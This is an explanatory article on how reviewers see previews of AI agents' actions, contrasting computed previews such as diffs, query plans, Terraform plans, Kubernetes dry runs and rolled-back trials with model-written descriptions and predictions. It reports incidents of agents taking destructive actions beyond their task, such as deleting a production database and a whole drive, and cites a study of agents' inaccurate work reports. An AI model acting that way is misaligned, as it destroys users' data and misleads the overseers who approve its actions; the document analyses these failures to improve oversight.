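# Mechanically derived and model-written previews of agent actions

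## What is a preview of an agent's action, and who writes it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so many agents stop before a consequential one and ask a reviewer for approval. A preview is whatever the reviewer sees about the action's effects before approving it. It may be a list of changed lines, a count of affected rows, a simulated account balance, or a sentence such as "Cleans up old log files". Some previews come from a program that has examined the action and the system it will act on, and others come from a model, usually the one that proposed the action.

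### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

A language model by itself only produces text. Sebastian Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines an agent as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from its environment. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. The harness gives the model access to files and the command line, determines which actions need permission, and runs the loop. On each pass, the model gathers context, acts and checks the result, and it repeats these steps until the task is done.

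The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. To run a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes), Claude writes the command and may fill in other fields, such as a time limit. To edit a file, it gives the file's path, the text to find and its replacement. The harness then carries out the request or refuses it. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt can shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

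Most harnesses let harmless tool calls through. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the model in Claude Code's manual mode can read files in its working directory and run a built-in set of read-only commands without approval. File edits and other shell commands bring up an approval prompt, and the harness holds the tool call until it receives a decision.

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains how approval works for developers who build their own applications on the same harness. The harness passes the application the tool's name and inputs, then waits, indefinitely if necessary, for an answer of allow or deny. The sample code prints the command, along with a description if the model supplied one, and asks for a y or an n. Any answer except y counts as a refusal, and Claude is told of the refusal and may try another approach. The application can also change the inputs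 before allowing the call, for example to confine a command to one directory, and Claude is not told. The action that runs can therefore differ from the one on the screen, which a technical guarantee called binding would prevent.

The reviewer can also be a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, and most actions run without anyone being asked. Anthropic reports that this has been the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor since version 2.1.283. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends approval requests to the user by default, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setting that sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead. That agent checks for destructive actions, data theft, probing for credentials and lasting damage to security. The setting changes only the reviewer, and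 the main agent keeps the same limits on files and network access, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

Developers can also require a prompt for a particular tool. In a code sample from Anthropic, a tool that deletes customer records has a policy of always asking and a "destructive" label, which sends the call to the application even in auto mode. The label applies only to that tool, so it does not cover an agent that deletes the same records with a shell command.

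Some tools offer a dry run, in which the tool works out what it would do and reports it without making the change. For instance, the file-copying program rsync has an option that lists the files it would transfer without transferring them. Developers have to build this mode into each tool, and often they haven't. The standard Linux command for deleting files, rm, has no dry run.

### An invented example: removing the test accounts

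The following case is invented, but the database features in it are ordinary ones. A company keeps its customers in a database table named `accounts`, with one row for each account, and their purchases in a second table named `orders`. Over the years its developers have added 40 accounts of their own for trying things out. A user asks an agent to remove the test accounts. The agent proposes this command:

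`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`

Beside it stands the agent's description: "Removes the 40 test accounts".

If the reviewer approves, the command will delete 312 accounts and 1,905 orders. The deletions have two causes, and only one is visible in the command.

The visible cause is the pattern in the command. The command is in SQL, the language most databases take instructions in. As PostgreSQL's *DELETE* explains for one widely used database, DELETE removes every row of the named table that satisfies the condition after WHERE. Here the condition uses LIKE to compare the email address with a pattern, in which a percent sign stands for any run of characters, including none. A LIKE pattern has to match the whole address, so PostgreSQL's *Pattern Matching* says to put a percent sign at both ends to find something anywhere inside a string. The agent's command does this, so it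 matches any address containing "test", even inside a longer word. The matches include the developers' accounts, but also customers whose addresses contain "contest" or "greatest". Of the 312 matching rows, 40 are test accounts and 272 are customers.

The other cause is the design of the `orders` table. An order without an account would make little sense, and a database can rule such orders out with a foreign key, a rule that the account number on each order must match a row in `accounts`. By default, according to PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, the database raises an error if someone tries to delete an account that orders still refer to. The designer can instead choose a cascade, which automatically deletes those orders along with the account. In the example, somebody chose the cascade when they set up the table, perhaps years before anyone ran an agent on it.

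That choice may be defensible. PostgreSQL's documentation suggests a cascade when the dependent rows are part of what they refer to and cannot exist without it, like the individual lines of an order. For independent things it suggests an error, so that anyone who means to delete both has to write two commands. Designers could reasonably disagree about whether a customer's orders are part of the account or separate records. But the choice matters greatly to the reviewer, because the command is worded the same either way. Under the default rule, it would have failed if any of the 312 accounts had an order, and the company would have lost nothing.

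The database does not issue a warning on its own either. PostgreSQL returns a count of deleted rows, but only after the deletion succeeds. Cockroach Labs' *Foreign key*, documentation for another SQL database, cautions that a cascade does not list what it deletes or updates.

The agent's description is accurate but incomplete. The command does remove the 40 test accounts, but it also deletes the 272 customers and all the orders. A reader of the description would naturally assume that the command deletes only the 40 accounts.

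### Four kinds of text on one screen

An approval screen for this command could show up to four kinds of text. They have different origins, though they may appear together in the same typeface.

| Text | Who or what writes it | What it is made from | In the test-accounts case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw call | The model that proposes the action | The model's choice of tool and inputs | `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` |
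| Computed preview | A program | The action and the current state of the system | "312 rows in accounts match" |
| Model-written description | Usually the model that proposes the action | The request and whatever else the model has in its context | "Removes the 40 test accounts" |
| Predicted preview | A model | The action and the model's expectations about the system | `DELETE 40` |

The model wrote the raw call, just as it wrote the description, but the call is the action itself, the text that the harness will pass on and the system will execute. It doesn't state its effects, so the reader has to work them out and may need facts that aren't in it. For example, nobody can tell from the DELETE command how many customers have "test" in their addresses, or that the cascade exists.

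Other calls are easier to read. An edit call in Claude Code contains both the old text and the new, so the reader can see what will be replaced. A call to write a whole file is less informative because it contains the path and the new contents but not the old contents. Anthropic notes that this tool overwrites any file already at that path.

A computed preview can fill that gap, because the program that produces it inspects the system as well as the call. For files, the usual preview is a diff, which lists the lines a change would add and remove. Letta, which makes software for building agents, includes an optional diff field in its approval requests, so an application can show proposed file changes before the user approves them. The output of a dry run is also a computed preview. For the DELETE command, the harness could count the matching rows before asking for approval and show the count.

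A count of the matching accounts would be correct but incomplete. A preview's coverage is the share of an action's real effects that it can show. The command deletes 312 accounts and 1,905 orders, or 2,217 rows in total, so the count covers about 14 percent of the deleted rows.

A model writes a description from the text in its context, such as the user's request, files it has opened, and the output of earlier commands. A number in the description, such as 40, might come from a query the agent just ran, an old note in the project's files, or a guess, and the description would read the same in each case. In Anthropic's published input format for Claude Code, the description of a shell command is an optional field in the same tool call as the command. The description is there for people to read. The shell runs only the command field, so changing or removing the description would not change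 what the command does.

Such descriptions can be much longer than a phrase. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model explores a project without editing its source files, then presents a plan of its proposed changes for the user to approve before the edits begin. Many of the tool calls that will carry out the plan do not exist at that point, so the user has little besides the model's account to judge the plan by.

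A model also writes predicted previews, in which it forecasts the state or output that would follow the action, without running anything. For example, it might predict that the database would return `DELETE 40`. PostgreSQL reports a successful deletion in exactly that form, but the true report for this command would be `DELETE 312`. Unlike a description, which reads as someone's summary, a prediction can look like a measured result, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for a computed preview if the screen has no labels.

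Software makers' use of the word "preview" does little to show whether a program or a model produced the text. Letta's approval requests include diffs to "preview" file changes, and a program can compute those diffs. Claude Code has a tool that one agent uses to send a message to another, and the model can attach a summary, typically of five to ten words. Anthropic calls the line that appears on the screen a one-line preview. If the model leaves the summary out of a plain-text message, Claude Code uses the message's first line instead, so the same spot on the screen can hold either the model's paraphrase or a mechanical extract. This matters little here because sending the message needs no approval, but the same ambiguity on an approval screen would leave a reviewer unsure where a statement came from.

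Suppose the reviewer of the DELETE command has all four texts on the screen: the command itself, which takes some knowledge of SQL to read; a count of 312; a sentence containing the number 40; and a forecast, also of 40. The reviewer can approve with one keystroke. Which of these texts gives the reviewer a reason to do so?

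## How does a tool compute a preview, and what does each kind establish?

Two programs that work correctly can show different numbers for the same action. For the command that deletes the test accounts, PostgreSQL can estimate 500 rows from statistics or count 312 by running the deletion and then undoing it, depending on which preview the harness requests. Neither figure includes the 1,905 orders. To judge such a number, a reviewer needs to know what the program examined and how much of the action it carried out.

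Software engineers developed the five methods below for people who were about to change something themselves. A harness can use any of them before it asks for approval.

### Text diffs

The deletions and insertions in a text diff form an edit script, which turns the old version of a file into the new one. Many edit scripts can do this for any pair of files, including one that deletes every old line and inserts every new one, so a diff program looks for the shortest. Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, showed that this is the same problem as finding the shortest path through a grid. Git, which most developers use to track file changes, uses his method by default.

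Suppose a company runs a three-line script every night, and an agent proposes to change the order of the lines. The old version reads `backup`, `delete_old_files`, `send_report`. The new version reads `delete_old_files`, `backup`, `send_report`.

The grid's columns stand for the old lines and its rows for the new lines, as Schindelin (2009) explains in a comment in the source code of JGit, a version of Git written in Java. The path runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. A step to the right deletes an old line, and a step down inserts a new one. Where an old line and a new line are identical, the path can take a diagonal step, which keeps the line and doesn't count as an edit.

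Myers's algorithm works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, until it reaches the far corner. With no edits it gets nowhere here, because the two first lines differ. With one edit it can delete `backup` and then keep `delete_old_files`. With a second edit it inserts `backup` again, and it can then keep `send_report` and finish. The diff is therefore:

```
-backup
 delete_old_files
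+backup
 send_report
```

A minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign an inserted one. Another equally short script inserts `delete_old_files` at the top and deletes the copy below `backup`. Two correct diff programs could therefore print different diffs for this change.

The method is fast when the versions are similar. Myers showed that its running time grows with N times D, where N is the combined length of the two files and D is the number of edits in the shortest script. For two 1,000-line versions that differ by four edits, N times D is 8,000, while the full grid has a million cells. This is fast enough for a harness to compute a diff for every file edit.

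A diff shows exactly how a file's text changes. Applying the edits to the old file produces the new one, and every unmarked line is the same in both. But a diff doesn't show what the file does. For example, if a nightly script backs up old files before deleting them, and an edit makes it delete them first, that night's backup won't include them. The diff shows this as one moved line, and a harmless swap would look the same, so the reviewer has to know what the commands do to see the problem.

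Diffs are also of little use for the test accounts, because the agent would change rows in a database and there is no pair of text files to compare.

### Query plans

A database can show how it would carry out a command before running it. In PostgreSQL, putting EXPLAIN in front of a command displays the plan made by a component called the planner, according to PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN*. The planner chooses how to find the rows, such as by reading a whole table or looking values up in an index. To choose, it estimates how many rows each step will produce, and EXPLAIN prints those estimates.

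In the basic calculation, the planner multiplies the number of rows in the table by the selectivity, its estimate of the fraction of rows that will satisfy the condition. In an example from *Row Estimation Examples*, a part of the PostgreSQL manual hosted by Crunchy Data, the table has 10,000 rows and the selectivity is 0.100697, which gives an estimate of 1,007 rows.

Both inputs are approximate. PostgreSQL does not update its stored row counts with every change, so they are usually somewhat out of date. The planner scales them to the table's current physical size. It derives the selectivity from statistics about each column, such as a list of the most common values. PostgreSQL gathers these statistics from a random sample of rows, so an estimate can change after a new sample even if the data has not. If a table has recently changed a lot, the PostgreSQL documentation suggests collecting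 new statistics manually instead of waiting for the automatic process.

The estimates can still be very good. In one example from PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, the planner estimates that a condition will select 7,001 rows, and it selects 7,000. The condition selects values below a limit in a column of unique whole numbers, which is about the easiest case to estimate. A search for "test" anywhere in an email address is harder, because a summary of the column contains little information about the text inside its values. The manual also gives an example in which every estimate is exactly right, but notes that this is quite unusual in practice.

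Suppose the `accounts` table in the invented example has 25,000 rows, and the planner arrives at a selectivity of 0.02. It then estimates 500 rows. Without its cost figures, the plan would look like this:

```
Delete on accounts  (rows=0)
  ->  Seq Scan on accounts  (rows=500)
        Filter: (email ~~ '%test%'::text)
```

"Seq Scan" means that PostgreSQL would read the whole table in order, and `~~` is its internal symbol for LIKE. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, the row count is the number of rows a step passes on, not the number it processes. The first line shows zero because the Delete step here passes on no rows. If a harness copied that number into a preview, it would wrongly show the reviewer that the command deletes nothing.

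The plan establishes that PostgreSQL can interpret the command, and it shows which table PostgreSQL would search and what condition it would apply. Sometimes it also shows tables that the command doesn't mention. In PostgreSQL, child tables can inherit from a parent table, and in the manual's example, the plan for updating a parent also lists its three child tables.

Cascaded deletes don't appear in an EXPLAIN plan. The plan above omits the `orders` table, which holds most of the rows the command would delete. In the 2023 mailing-list thread *EXPLAIN and FK references?*, a user asked whether any EXPLAIN option shows the plans behind foreign-key checks, and the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane replied that none does so directly.

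An estimate of 500 is about 60 percent too high, but it would still be useful next to a description that mentions 40 accounts, because the gap is too large to ignore. An estimate close to 40 would be much weaker evidence that the description is right, because the planner could reach it by chance while the command matched several hundred rows.

### Infrastructure plans

Terraform is a program from HashiCorp that creates and changes servers, networks and other cloud resources. Users describe the resources they want in text files, called the configuration, and Terraform works out what to change. The `terraform plan` command lists those changes without making them.

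Terraform also keeps its own record of the resources it manages, called the state. By default, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, planning takes three steps:

1. Terraform reads the current settings of the existing resources, to bring its state up to date.
2. It compares the configuration with the state and notes the differences.
3. It proposes actions that would make the resources match the configuration.

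A plan can therefore show much more than a text diff of the same edit. Suppose an agent changes one word in the configuration, to move a server to another of the cloud company's locations. The text diff has one line out and one line in. To plan the change, Terraform consults a plug-in for that particular cloud, called a provider. The provider can respond that this setting is fixed once a server exists, so Terraform has to destroy the server and create a new one. In the sample response in Mintlify's *execution plans*, the server's location is one of two settings that require a replacement. The plan for the agent's edit would end like this:

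`Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.`

Some values don't exist yet when Terraform makes the plan. The cloud assigns a new server its identifier and public address when it creates the server, so the provider returns them as unknown. Terraform prints `(known after apply)` in their place, where "apply" means carrying out the plan. If the configuration uses the new address elsewhere, such as in a firewall rule, that value is unknown too. These marks show a reviewer exactly which values the plan leaves open, whereas the query plan above has no such mark for the missing orders.

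A Terraform plan establishes which actions Terraform would take on the resources it manages, given their settings when it read them. Those actions could still fail, for instance if the cloud provider refuses a request because the customer has reached a limit on servers. The plan also doesn't show the data stored in the resources. If an agent removed the customer's database from the configuration, the plan would list one resource to destroy but wouldn't show that it held 25,000 accounts.

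The options used to create a plan also affect what it shows. Users can speed up planning by turning off the first step, but HashiCorp cautions that Terraform then ignores changes made outside Terraform, which could make the plan incomplete or incorrect. Another option limits the plan to chosen resources and their dependencies. A reviewer who sees only the final count of additions and deletions can't tell whether the agent used either option.

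Other people may also change the resources after Terraform makes the plan, so HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply it later. For automated checks, it can print the plan in a machine-readable format. It can also return an exit code of 2 if the plan contains changes and 0 if it doesn't, so a harness could skip the approval prompt when the code is 0.

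### Server-side dry runs

Terraform works out its list of actions before sending any of them to the cloud. In a server-side dry run, the client sends the real request to the real server, which processes it almost to the end.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers this. Users describe what should be running in records called objects, and they send a central API server requests to create, change or delete those objects. The server checks each request and stores the result. Programs called controllers watch the stored objects and act on them, for example by starting or stopping software.

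A client asks Kubernetes for a dry run by adding `dryRun=All` to the request. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server then checks that the client has permission to make the change, fills in default values, merges a partial change into the existing object, and checks that the result has a valid form. It also runs admission control, a series of checks and automatic edits that each organization can extend with its own rules. Finally, it returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. If the real request would have failed, the client should get the same error. For example, according to the design document, *KEP-576* (2018), a dry run of a request to create an object under a name already in use returns the usual "already exists" error.

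Kubernetes also has a client-side dry run, which only prints the object that the user's computer would send. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that this is often not enough, because the server may fill in defaults that the user didn't expect and merging lists can put items in a surprising order. Some organizations also run webhooks, separate programs that the server contacts during admission control and that can rewrite the request. If a company's webhook added a monitoring program to everything its developers deployed, the client-side dry run would not show that program.

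A webhook could change something elsewhere while it handles a dry-run request, so the server rejects any dry run that would call a webhook with side effects. Developers can declare that their webhook has no side effects, or none during dry runs, and the server then lets the dry run proceed. The promise that a dry run changes nothing therefore depends partly on whether those declarations are true.

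Kubernetes accepts `dryRun` without a value, but according to the design document, an empty value leaves the request in its normal, modifying mode. A harness that sent `?dryRun` instead of `?dryRun=All` would make the change instead of previewing it.

A dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so an agent that can preview a deletion with its own credentials can also carry it out. To prevent this, a developer can have the harness hold the credentials and run the preview for the agent.

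A successful dry run establishes that the server would have accepted the request at that moment, and it shows roughly what the server would have stored. Some details will differ in the real run, including unique identifiers, timestamps and network addresses that the server assigns. Kubernetes also advises against relying on any value that an automatic edit sets during admission control. This somewhat weakens the case for running the preview on the server, since those edits are among the things a client-side dry run misses. But many webhooks presumably make the same edit every time, so the preview still shows the reviewer that an edit will happen, even if a value in it later changes.

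The dry run's larger omission is everything that happens after storage. When a client really deletes an object, the server first records a deletion time on it. Controllers with cleanup to do can then start at any time and in any order, and the server removes the object once they have finished. A dry run records no deletion time, so the cleanup never starts and the preview can't show it. A dry run of a request for ten copies of a program can also succeed even if the machines have room for only three.

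Developers can combine a dry run with a diff. Kubernetes has a command that compares the object from a dry run with the one now stored and shows only the differences.

### Simulated execution

In a simulated execution, a program runs the action on a snapshot of the system, or in a way the system can undo, and reports what changed.

Blockchain wallets use this method because a blockchain transaction can be hard to read and nearly impossible to reverse. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, which is one such ledger, a transaction can run stored programs that move money and other assets. The text of the transaction may name only one of these programs, so a user can't easily tell from it who will end up with which assets.

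Ethereum's *eth_simulateV1* specifies a standard way to preview transactions. The wallet sends a list of proposed calls to one of the network's computers and can choose which block, or point in the ledger's history, to start from. The default is the latest block. The computer runs the calls in order on that block's data, with each call building on the results of the last, and creates no transactions. On request, the output includes a log entry for every transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, so a program can add up the transfers for each account.

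For instance, the documentation for *simulateCalls*, a function in the software library viem, has an example in which one account sends 2 ether to one address and 1 ether to another. The preview would show the sender losing 3 ether, before fees. The function can also return such asset changes directly.

The simulation shows what the calls would do to the chosen block's data, but the network might not accept them. By default, the simulation skips many of the usual checks, and even its stricter mode skips the sender and signature checks. The caller can also replace balances or program code before the run, which is useful for testing, but the resulting balances then describe a hypothetical account. The ledger may change between the simulation and the real transaction.

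Databases can run a trial on the real data, because they let users group commands into a transaction and then cancel the whole group. In PostgreSQL, BEGIN starts the transaction and ROLLBACK cancels it. The ANALYZE option makes EXPLAIN execute the command and print the actual row counts next to the estimates. To keep the data unchanged, PostgreSQL recommends placing the command between BEGIN and ROLLBACK. For the test accounts, the harness would send:

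```
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%';
ROLLBACK;
```

Without the cost and timing figures, the output would be:

```
Delete on accounts  (rows=0) (actual rows=0)
  ->  Seq Scan on accounts  (rows=500) (actual rows=312)
        Filter: (email ~~ '%test%'::text)
        Rows Removed by Filter: 24688
Trigger for constraint orders_account_id_fkey: calls=312
```

The output now shows the true count of 312 beside the estimate of 500. Only the last line relates to the orders. PostgreSQL carries out a cascade with a trigger, a procedure that runs automatically when a row changes. Here it calls the trigger once for each deleted account, so the line would show 312 calls whether those customers had placed no orders or a million. In a mailing-list reply, *Extremely slow DELETE with cascade foreign keys*, Herrera posted real output with the same gap, from a rolled-back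 deletion with a cascade. It shows one deleted row and one trigger call, but no count of the dependent rows.

The harness could also run the plain DELETE command inside the transaction, and PostgreSQL would return `DELETE 312`. This is slightly better than counting the matching rows with a separate query, because a trigger can block some of the deletions. The reported number is then lower than the number of matching rows, according to PostgreSQL. The harness could add a RETURNING clause to list the email address from each deleted row, though the list would still contain only accounts. A reviewer who saw a customer's address containing "contest" in that list would probably realize what had gone wrong.

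To reveal the orders, the preview has to count the other table too:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;                       -- 48210
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%';    -- DELETE 312
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;                       -- 46305
ROLLBACK;
```

The difference is 1,905. In a busy database it could be slightly off, because at PostgreSQL's default setting the second count would include orders that customers placed after the first count. The harness can avoid this by choosing a stricter transaction setting, which makes both counts ignore other users' changes.

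This method works only if somebody has thought to count `orders`. A harness could instead look up in the database which tables have foreign keys to `accounts`. PostgreSQL also has a built-in view, `pg_stat_xact_all_tables`, that counts the actions on each table so far in the current transaction. The cascade deletes the orders within the same transaction, so the view should show 1,905 deletions for `orders`. It should also show deletions in any other table the cascade reaches, such as one holding the individual lines of each order. With these figures, the preview would cover all 2,217 deleted rows instead of 14 percent of them.

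A trial run can be slow, because the database carries out most of the real command. Conal, in *Poor performance with ON DELETE CASCADE*, reported a deletion in which 115 calls to one cascade trigger took 93 seconds. Until the rollback, other users who try to change the same rows have to wait. A rollback reverses only what happened inside the database, so it can't recall an email that a trigger has sent.

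The trial can also miss errors. Designers can set certain checks to run only at the end of a transaction, and according to the PostgreSQL documentation, EXPLAIN ANALYZE does not take these into account. The rollback cancels the transaction before the checks run, so a command can succeed in the trial and fail when someone runs it for real.

### Comparison, estimate and trial execution

These five kinds of preview use three methods. A comparison lists the differences between two versions or records. It can be exact, but only about what it compares. An estimate applies statistics to the action, so it can be wrong even if nothing changes before the action runs. A trial execution runs some or all of the action's steps, and its coverage depends on where the run stops and what the program measures.

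These kinds overlap somewhat. A Terraform plan is mainly a comparison, but it also relies on the provider's rules about which changes require replacing a resource. A count of the matching accounts is closest to a comparison, because the database tests every row against the condition.

| Method | Preview | What the program uses | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Text diff | The old and new versions of a file | Exactly which lines differ | What the file does when a program runs or reads it |
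| Comparison | Infrastructure plan | The configuration, the state and the current settings of managed resources | Which resources the tool would create, change or destroy | Values known only after apply, the data inside resources, and whether the cloud will accept the changes |
| Estimate | Database query plan | The command and statistics about the tables | How the database would find the rows, and roughly how many (500 for the test accounts) | The true count, and rows that a cascade deletes |
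| Trial execution | Server-side dry run | The real request and the server's current data | Whether the server would accept the request, and roughly what it would store | Everything that controllers do after storage |
| Trial execution | Simulated execution | The action and a snapshot, or live data inside a transaction | What the action did in the trial (312 accounts, plus 1,905 orders if the preview counts that table) | Anything the preview doesn't measure, effects outside the system, and later changes to the data |

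## What is a model's own account of an action based on?

For many actions, the harness can't compute a preview. Some tools have no dry run, and a harness can't book a seat on an airline's website and then roll the booking back. The reviewer then has only the action itself and what the model writes about it, which may describe the action or forecast its result. In both cases the model writes before the action runs, so the text can't be based on the action's real effects.

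### Where descriptions appear

The shortest descriptions accompany shell commands. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, the model runs a command by filling in the fields of a tool. According to Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, a required field holds the exact command, and an optional field holds a brief description that the program shows to the user for confirmation. Claude Code has a similar field, and its instructions to the model call for five to ten words in the active voice. One of its examples describes `npm install` as "Install package dependencies".

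In a plan mode, the user might approve a step such as "remove the unused test data". Many commands would fit that phrase, and the model chooses one later.

Browser agents operate websites by clicking and typing. Before a purchase, the agent may stop and write a message like "I'm ready to order two tickets for $84. Shall I continue?" The action itself may be a click at a pair of screen coordinates, and a reader can't tell from those what is being bought. The user can still look at the page, but someone who reads only the message depends on the model for the price, date and number of tickets.

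Coding agents also write the text of pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. The reviewer sees the model's explanation above a diff. A diff doesn't show what the program will do, so many reviewers will read the explanation to find out.

### How a description arises

A language model writes text a small piece at a time and chooses each piece based on everything already in its context. The agent in the invented example writes its proposed DELETE command and the description in one go, from the same context. If it writes the command first, the description can also draw on the command. Neither the database nor the harness adds any information in between.

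Suppose the agent correctly learns from the project's notes that the developers keep 40 test accounts and that the addresses of these accounts all contain "test". It then wrongly assumes that no other address contains the word. We can call this assumption a belief without settling whether models have beliefs in the way people do. The agent relies on this belief both when it chooses the pattern `'%test%'` and when it writes "Removes the 40 test accounts", so the command and the sentence agree because they contain the same mistake.

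Agreement between an agent's command and its description of that command is therefore weak evidence that the agent judged the command correctly. If an agent misjudges the scope of one command in 20 and always describes the command according to the same belief, a reviewer who compares the descriptions with the commands will catch none of those mistakes. If a separate check is also wrong one time in 20, but independently of the agent, both will be wrong on only one command in 400. These numbers are made up, and real checks are rarely fully independent, but a second check has to use different information to be of much use.

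Asking the model to explain the command again may not help, because the new explanation draws on the same context. The explanation can improve if the model first queries the number of matching rows, since the result is added to the context.

Unlike a computed preview, a description can state what the agent was trying to do. That helps a reader interpret the preview, since a count of 312 rows is alarming only to someone who expected about 40.

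### How descriptions go wrong

Some descriptions are true but omit an important effect, as the agent's sentence about the test accounts omits the orders. This is more likely in short formats, because ten words leave little room for side effects, even if the model could identify them. For example, "Install package dependencies" is a fair summary of `npm install`, but it doesn't mention that npm can run the packages' own scripts during installation.

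A description can also misstate the command. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete log files more than 30 days old, and the agent writes this:

`find logs -type f -mtime +3 -delete`

The description reads "Delete logs older than 30 days", but the agent dropped a zero in the command, which deletes files last modified four or more days ago. This is the easiest error to catch because the description and the command don't match, although the reviewer has to know what `-mtime` means.

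Comparing the two texts is much less useful if the model misunderstands what its own command or code does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The code split a file of SQL commands into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did. A diff would have shown the new code correctly, and the agent's explanation matched the code's purpose, but no tables were created. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in more than a third of the agent reports they sampled.

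In other cases the model understands the command but is wrong about the system. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, recounts that the agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It hit a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the production data, but the request identified it only by a code beginning with `3d2c42fb`, so a reader couldn't tell from the request whether it belonged to staging or production.

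Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is another model-written account, written after the loss in answer to a question. It fits the events but can't establish what produced the request. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that Railway later recovered the data.

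An agent can also be wrong about the results of its own earlier commands. The AI Incident Database describes a case from July 2025, based on the account of Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. He asked Gemini CLI to move a folder's contents into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent began moving files as if it had succeeded. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file to the destination's name instead, so each file replaced the one before it. Only one file survived, according to the database. "Move the file into the new folder" would have been a reasonable description of each command if the folder had existed.

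Finally, a description can rely on information that is out of date. An agent may list a folder, find only old exports, and twenty minutes later propose deleting the old exports, although the user has since saved something else there. The model's general knowledge can also go out of date. According to Abdelwahab, at the time of the PocketOS accident Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but a deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Railway then extended the 48 hours to the API. A model trained before the change may still describe an API deletion as immediate. That mistake would be harmless, but if a company removed such a grace period, an outdated description could lead the reviewer to believe that a permanent deletion can be undone.

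### An accident with a description attached

In June 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked the agent to move a project folder from the Desktop to the D: drive. The agent was in a mode that runs commands without asking. The user's forum post, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, reproduces the command and its description from Cursor's records, which the user recovered and analyzed with a language model.

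The move succeeded. The agent then decided on its own to delete the source folder, which was now empty. It attached the description "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd" to a command that began like this, with the folder names shortened here:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\...\Desktop\...\""`

This line starts `cmd`, one of the two command programs in Windows, and has it run the text in quotation marks. In that text, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` also removes everything in it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation question. The path has its own quotation marks inside the outer pair, each with a backslash before it. In many programming languages, that backslash means that the quotation mark is part of the text and doesn't end it, but the Windows command programs don't follow this convention. The quoted text probably ended too early and left `rmdir` with a single backslash as its target,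 which on Windows means the top folder of the current drive.

`rmdir` started at the root of C: and worked down. It produced about 95 kilobytes of output, including many lines reporting that Windows had denied access to protected files. The user estimated that the command deleted about 200 gigabytes, including most of the installed software, and had to reinstall Windows. A Cursor employee replied that the company already knew of this problem with nested quotation marks.

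Nobody read the description before the command ran, so it didn't mislead a reviewer. But an approval prompt might not have prevented the loss. The description referred to an empty folder on the Desktop, and the command contained that folder's path. Both matched what the agent intended, so a reviewer who compared them carefully would have found no conflict. In another thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user lost files on a D: drive in the same way. A Cursor employee agreed there that reviewing the command doesn't catch this case well, because the command looks fine until Windows resolves the path.

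A preview would have revealed the problem only if it had passed the path through the same Windows programs. For example, the harness could have replaced `rmdir` with `dir`, which only lists a folder's contents, and run the line. That would probably have listed the top folder of the C: drive instead of an empty folder.

After the deletion, the agent wrote in its reasoning that a quotation problem had caused `rmdir` to delete the root of C: by mistake. This account was correct. The agent had the command's output in its context by then, but not when it wrote the description.

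### How a model predicts a result

Researchers use the term "language world model" for a model that writes predicted previews. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that receives a description of the environment, the history of the interaction and the proposed action, and predicts what the real environment would return.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) sets out what such a model has to approximate. In a real system, an action *a* first changes the current state *s* into a new state *s′*, and the new state then produces an output *o′*. The probability of each possible output is:

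`P(o′ | s, a) = ∫ Ω(o′ | s′) T(ds′ | s, a)`

T gives the probabilities of the new states, and Ω gives the probabilities of the outputs each new state can produce. The integral adds these up over all possible new states. For the test accounts, *s* is the full content of the database, *a* is the DELETE command, *s′* is the database without the deleted rows, and *o′* is the line `DELETE 312`. If no other user changes the database, chance plays no part, so T and Ω each put all the probability on one result.

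A language model can't read *s*, because a real database or file system is usually too large to fit in its context. Instead it gets *c(s)*, a text that describes part of the state, such as the table names and a few sample rows. According to the paper, this text may omit the evidence that decides the outcome. If *c(s)* includes the note about 40 test accounts but not the customers' addresses, `DELETE 40` is a sensible prediction, and a more capable model might well make the same one.

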